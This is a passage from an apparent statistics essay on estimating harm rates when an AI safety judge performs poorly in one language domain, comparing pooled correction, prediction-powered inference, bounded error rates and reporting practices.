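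One of the two successful measures, relative distance, is how far the average moves when the analyst removes a study. It would be a poor choice for finding a failing judge. Removing the failing domain from the ten raises the average sensitivity from 0.87 to 0.90, a change of 3.6%, which is below the 5% threshold Matsushima and colleagues used. The change would be even smaller with more working domains. The other measure, the standardised residual, compares a study's result with the prediction from the rest, much as the conflict check does, so it would flag the domain.

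Matsushima and colleagues advise against simply dropping influential studies. In their data, the average sensitivity stayed between 0.41 and 0.44 when they removed the suspected studies. Dropping the domain where an AI judge fails would improve the estimates for the other domains, but the evaluator would still need a harm rate for the dropped one.

Pooling can also affect whether an estimate triggers Morandi's warning, which applies when the slope β is below about 0.3. A rough equivalent for harm labels is the probability that J is below 0.3. In the failing domain, that probability is about 55% using only the domain's own labels and 49% under the mixture, but less than one in a billion under the normal model with τ = 0.4.

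After an alarm, the easiest next step is to reread the responses the judge missed. Marshall and Spiegelhalter caution that a few observations can make a whole group look divergent. With only seven misses, a couple of labelling mistakes would matter, as would annotators using a different definition of harm from the one in the judge's prompt. If the misses are real, the evaluator can revise the prompt or try another judge. As Fiedler points out, this needs no new human labels, because the new judge can label the same calibration responses.

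### Letting the average depend on the domain

Pooling would do less harm if it moved the failing domain towards a more suitable average. George and colleagues achieved this for small hospitals by letting the average depend on the number of patients. For AI judges, the corresponding model is

logit(Se_d) ∼ Normal(a + b·x_d, τ²),

where x_d is a known feature of the domain, such as the amount of web text in its language. Suppose the other languages imply a sensitivity of 0.60 for a language with as little text as the failing domain's. With ten labels there, the estimated sensitivity drops from 0.81 to 0.52 and the corrected harm rate rises from 3.6% to 5.6%. With no labels at all the rate would be 4.8%, compared with 3.2% without the feature.

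This works only if people have labelled responses in other domains with similar values of the feature, because those labels determine the slope b. If the failing domain is the only one in an unfamiliar script, a variable for script only separates it from the rest, and its estimate again depends on its own ten labels. An analyst with ten domains can also estimate the effect of only one or two features, and should choose them before seeing the results, since some feature will always match the domain that did worst. In the ultrasound data, how staff collected urine and whether a study included children without fever explained some of the variation, but several studies were still outliers. The larger Qwen3Guard's failure in Arabic would also be an outlier in a model based on web text.

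### Estimating harm without the judge's sensitivity

If the ten harmful responses came from a random sample of 100, they suggest a harm rate of 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17%. If the true rate were 3.6%, as the pooled correction implies, only about 0.3% of such samples would contain ten or more harmful responses. The correction uses the ten responses only to estimate sensitivity and ignores how often they occurred.

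Prediction-powered inference starts from that direct count and uses the judge to improve it. Let h be the harmful share of the labelled sample, p_L the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and p the flag rate over all responses. The tuned version, PPI++, is

estimated harm rate = h + λ(p − p_L).

If the labelled sample happened to contain more flagged responses than usual, it probably contained more harmful ones too, and the second term adjusts for that. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, note that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so a poor judge can make it noisier but can't push it systematically in one direction. In the present notation, Fiedler gives the best value as approximately

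λ = π(1 − π)·J / [p(1 − p)].

As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

In the failing domain, λ is 0.55. If the judge flagged five of the 100 labelled responses, three of them harmful, the estimate is 10% + 0.55 × (4.8% − 5%) = 9.9%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. Human labels alone have a standard error of 3.0 points, so adding the judge's output reduces the error only slightly. But the interval, roughly 4.5% to 15%, is much narrower than the 4.8% to 32% from correcting with the domain's own sensitivity estimate, and calculating it requires no data from the other domains.

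Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb that a judge is worth including if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the failing domain, the squared correlation is 0.15. A low value can also mean that harm is rare. For a working judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the squared correlation is 0.72 at a harm rate of 10% but only 0.42 at 2%.

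Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is too low for rare harm, because at a harm rate of 10% a random sample of 15 has a 21% chance of containing no harmful responses.

PPI++ can also be unreliable when the judge is very poor. On the biology answers that Fiedler studied, the true difference between the two models was 4.8 points, but the four PPI++ estimates ranged from 13 to 15 points, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. PPI++ did get the direction right, unlike the correction with shared error rates.

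Li and Ignatiadis extend prediction-powered inference to many problems at once. Their method makes an estimate for each problem, then shrinks it towards the average of the model's predictions for that problem. Here that average is the domain's flag rate, so the estimate doesn't move towards other domains' accuracy. Other domains still affect how far it moves, because Li and Ignatiadis choose the amount of shrinkage to minimise squared error averaged over all problems.

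A simplified version with one weight for every domain shows the consequence. Suppose all ten domains have a harm rate of 10% and 100 random labels each. The weight that minimises total squared error puts 52% on the domain's own estimate and 48% on its flag rate. This suits the nine working domains, where the flag rate is 10.8%. In the failing domain, where the flag rate is 4.8%, it produces a harm rate estimate of about 7.5%. With 99 working domains and one failing domain, the weight on the domain's own estimate drops to 26%, and the failing domain's estimated harm rate drops to about 6.2%. Even so, this estimate falls no lower than the raw flag rate, whereas the pooled correction fell below it to 3.6%.

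### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a fixed range. Each range is a 75% credible interval, computed from the human labels with a uniform prior. If the judge catches three of ten harmful cases, the range for sensitivity is 0.18 to 0.49. At a specificity of 0.98, the corrected harm rate must then be between 5.9% and 17%, which rules out the pooled estimate.

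Narrow ranges make estimates less noisy but bias them if they exclude the true value, which a 75% interval will do fairly often. Even so, the paper reports mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of competing methods. Using separate ranges for separate groups of responses reduced the error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest baseline. The paper groups responses by the judge's confidence, but an evaluator could group them by domain.

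The ranges must come from the domain's own labels. Suppose an evaluator instead required a sensitivity of at least 0.80 because the judge had achieved that in the other nine domains. The rate of caught harm can't exceed the flag rate, so π·Se ≤ p, and the estimated harm rate could be at most 0.048/0.80 = 6%. With unlimited judge labels, no number of human labels could raise the estimate above that limit. A hard bound taken from the working domains is therefore worse than partial pooling, which approaches the truth as human labels accumulate.

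### What to report for a doubtful domain

Fiedler recommends that evaluation reports state whether calibration is shared, what the intervals cover, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals. When those figures look bad, he advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable answer. For a domain that may be failing, reports should show the pooled and unpooled estimates side by side, with enough detail for a reader to see why they differ. The entries for such a domain could look like this.

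| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 100 random responses, 10 harmful, 3 of those flagged |
| Harm rate with pooled sensitivity | 3.6% (3.2% to 4.2%) |
| Harm rate with the domain's own sensitivity | 10% (4.8% to 32%) |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 9.9% (4.5% to 15%) |
| Chance of so few catches in a working domain | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm rate if sensitivity is only 0.23 | 13% |

The intervals in the second and third rows cover only uncertainty in the sensitivity. The last row uses the larger Qwen3Guard's sensitivity in romanised Hindi as a pessimistic but realistic value, and assumes a specificity of 0.98. If every flag were correct, the harm rate at that sensitivity would be 21%, the highest possible. A pessimistic limit like this is most useful where people have confirmed few or no harmful responses, because the pooled interval is then narrower than the evidence justifies.

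The prediction-powered interval in the table is wide enough to include 5%, so a developer whose limit is 5% could neither approve nor reject the domain. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either side would take around 730 random labels. If evaluators reported intervals this wide for every domain, developers might start to ignore them.

But in domains where the judge works, giving up pooling has a much smaller downside. If the harm rate is 2% and the judge catches nine out of ten harmful responses, the corrected interval is 1.9% to 2.2% with pooling and 1.8% to 3.1% without it. (At that rate, people would have to read about 500 random responses to find ten harmful ones.) Wrongly suspecting such a domain therefore raises its upper limit by about one percentage point, which is much less than the error from wrongly trusting the failing domain, whose harm rate is then understated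 by more than six points.

That difference justifies a sensitive alarm. *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* used a lenient 20% significance level, or 10% in each direction, for its first screening. With ten labelled harmful responses per domain, a 10% threshold would flag any domain where the judge caught seven or fewer. This threshold would detect a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 about 83% of the time and produce roughly one false alarm in a ten-domain evaluation. Each alarm would mean reading another 100 or so randomly chosen responses that the judge had not flagged, and bad luck in the original sample would not affect the new one.
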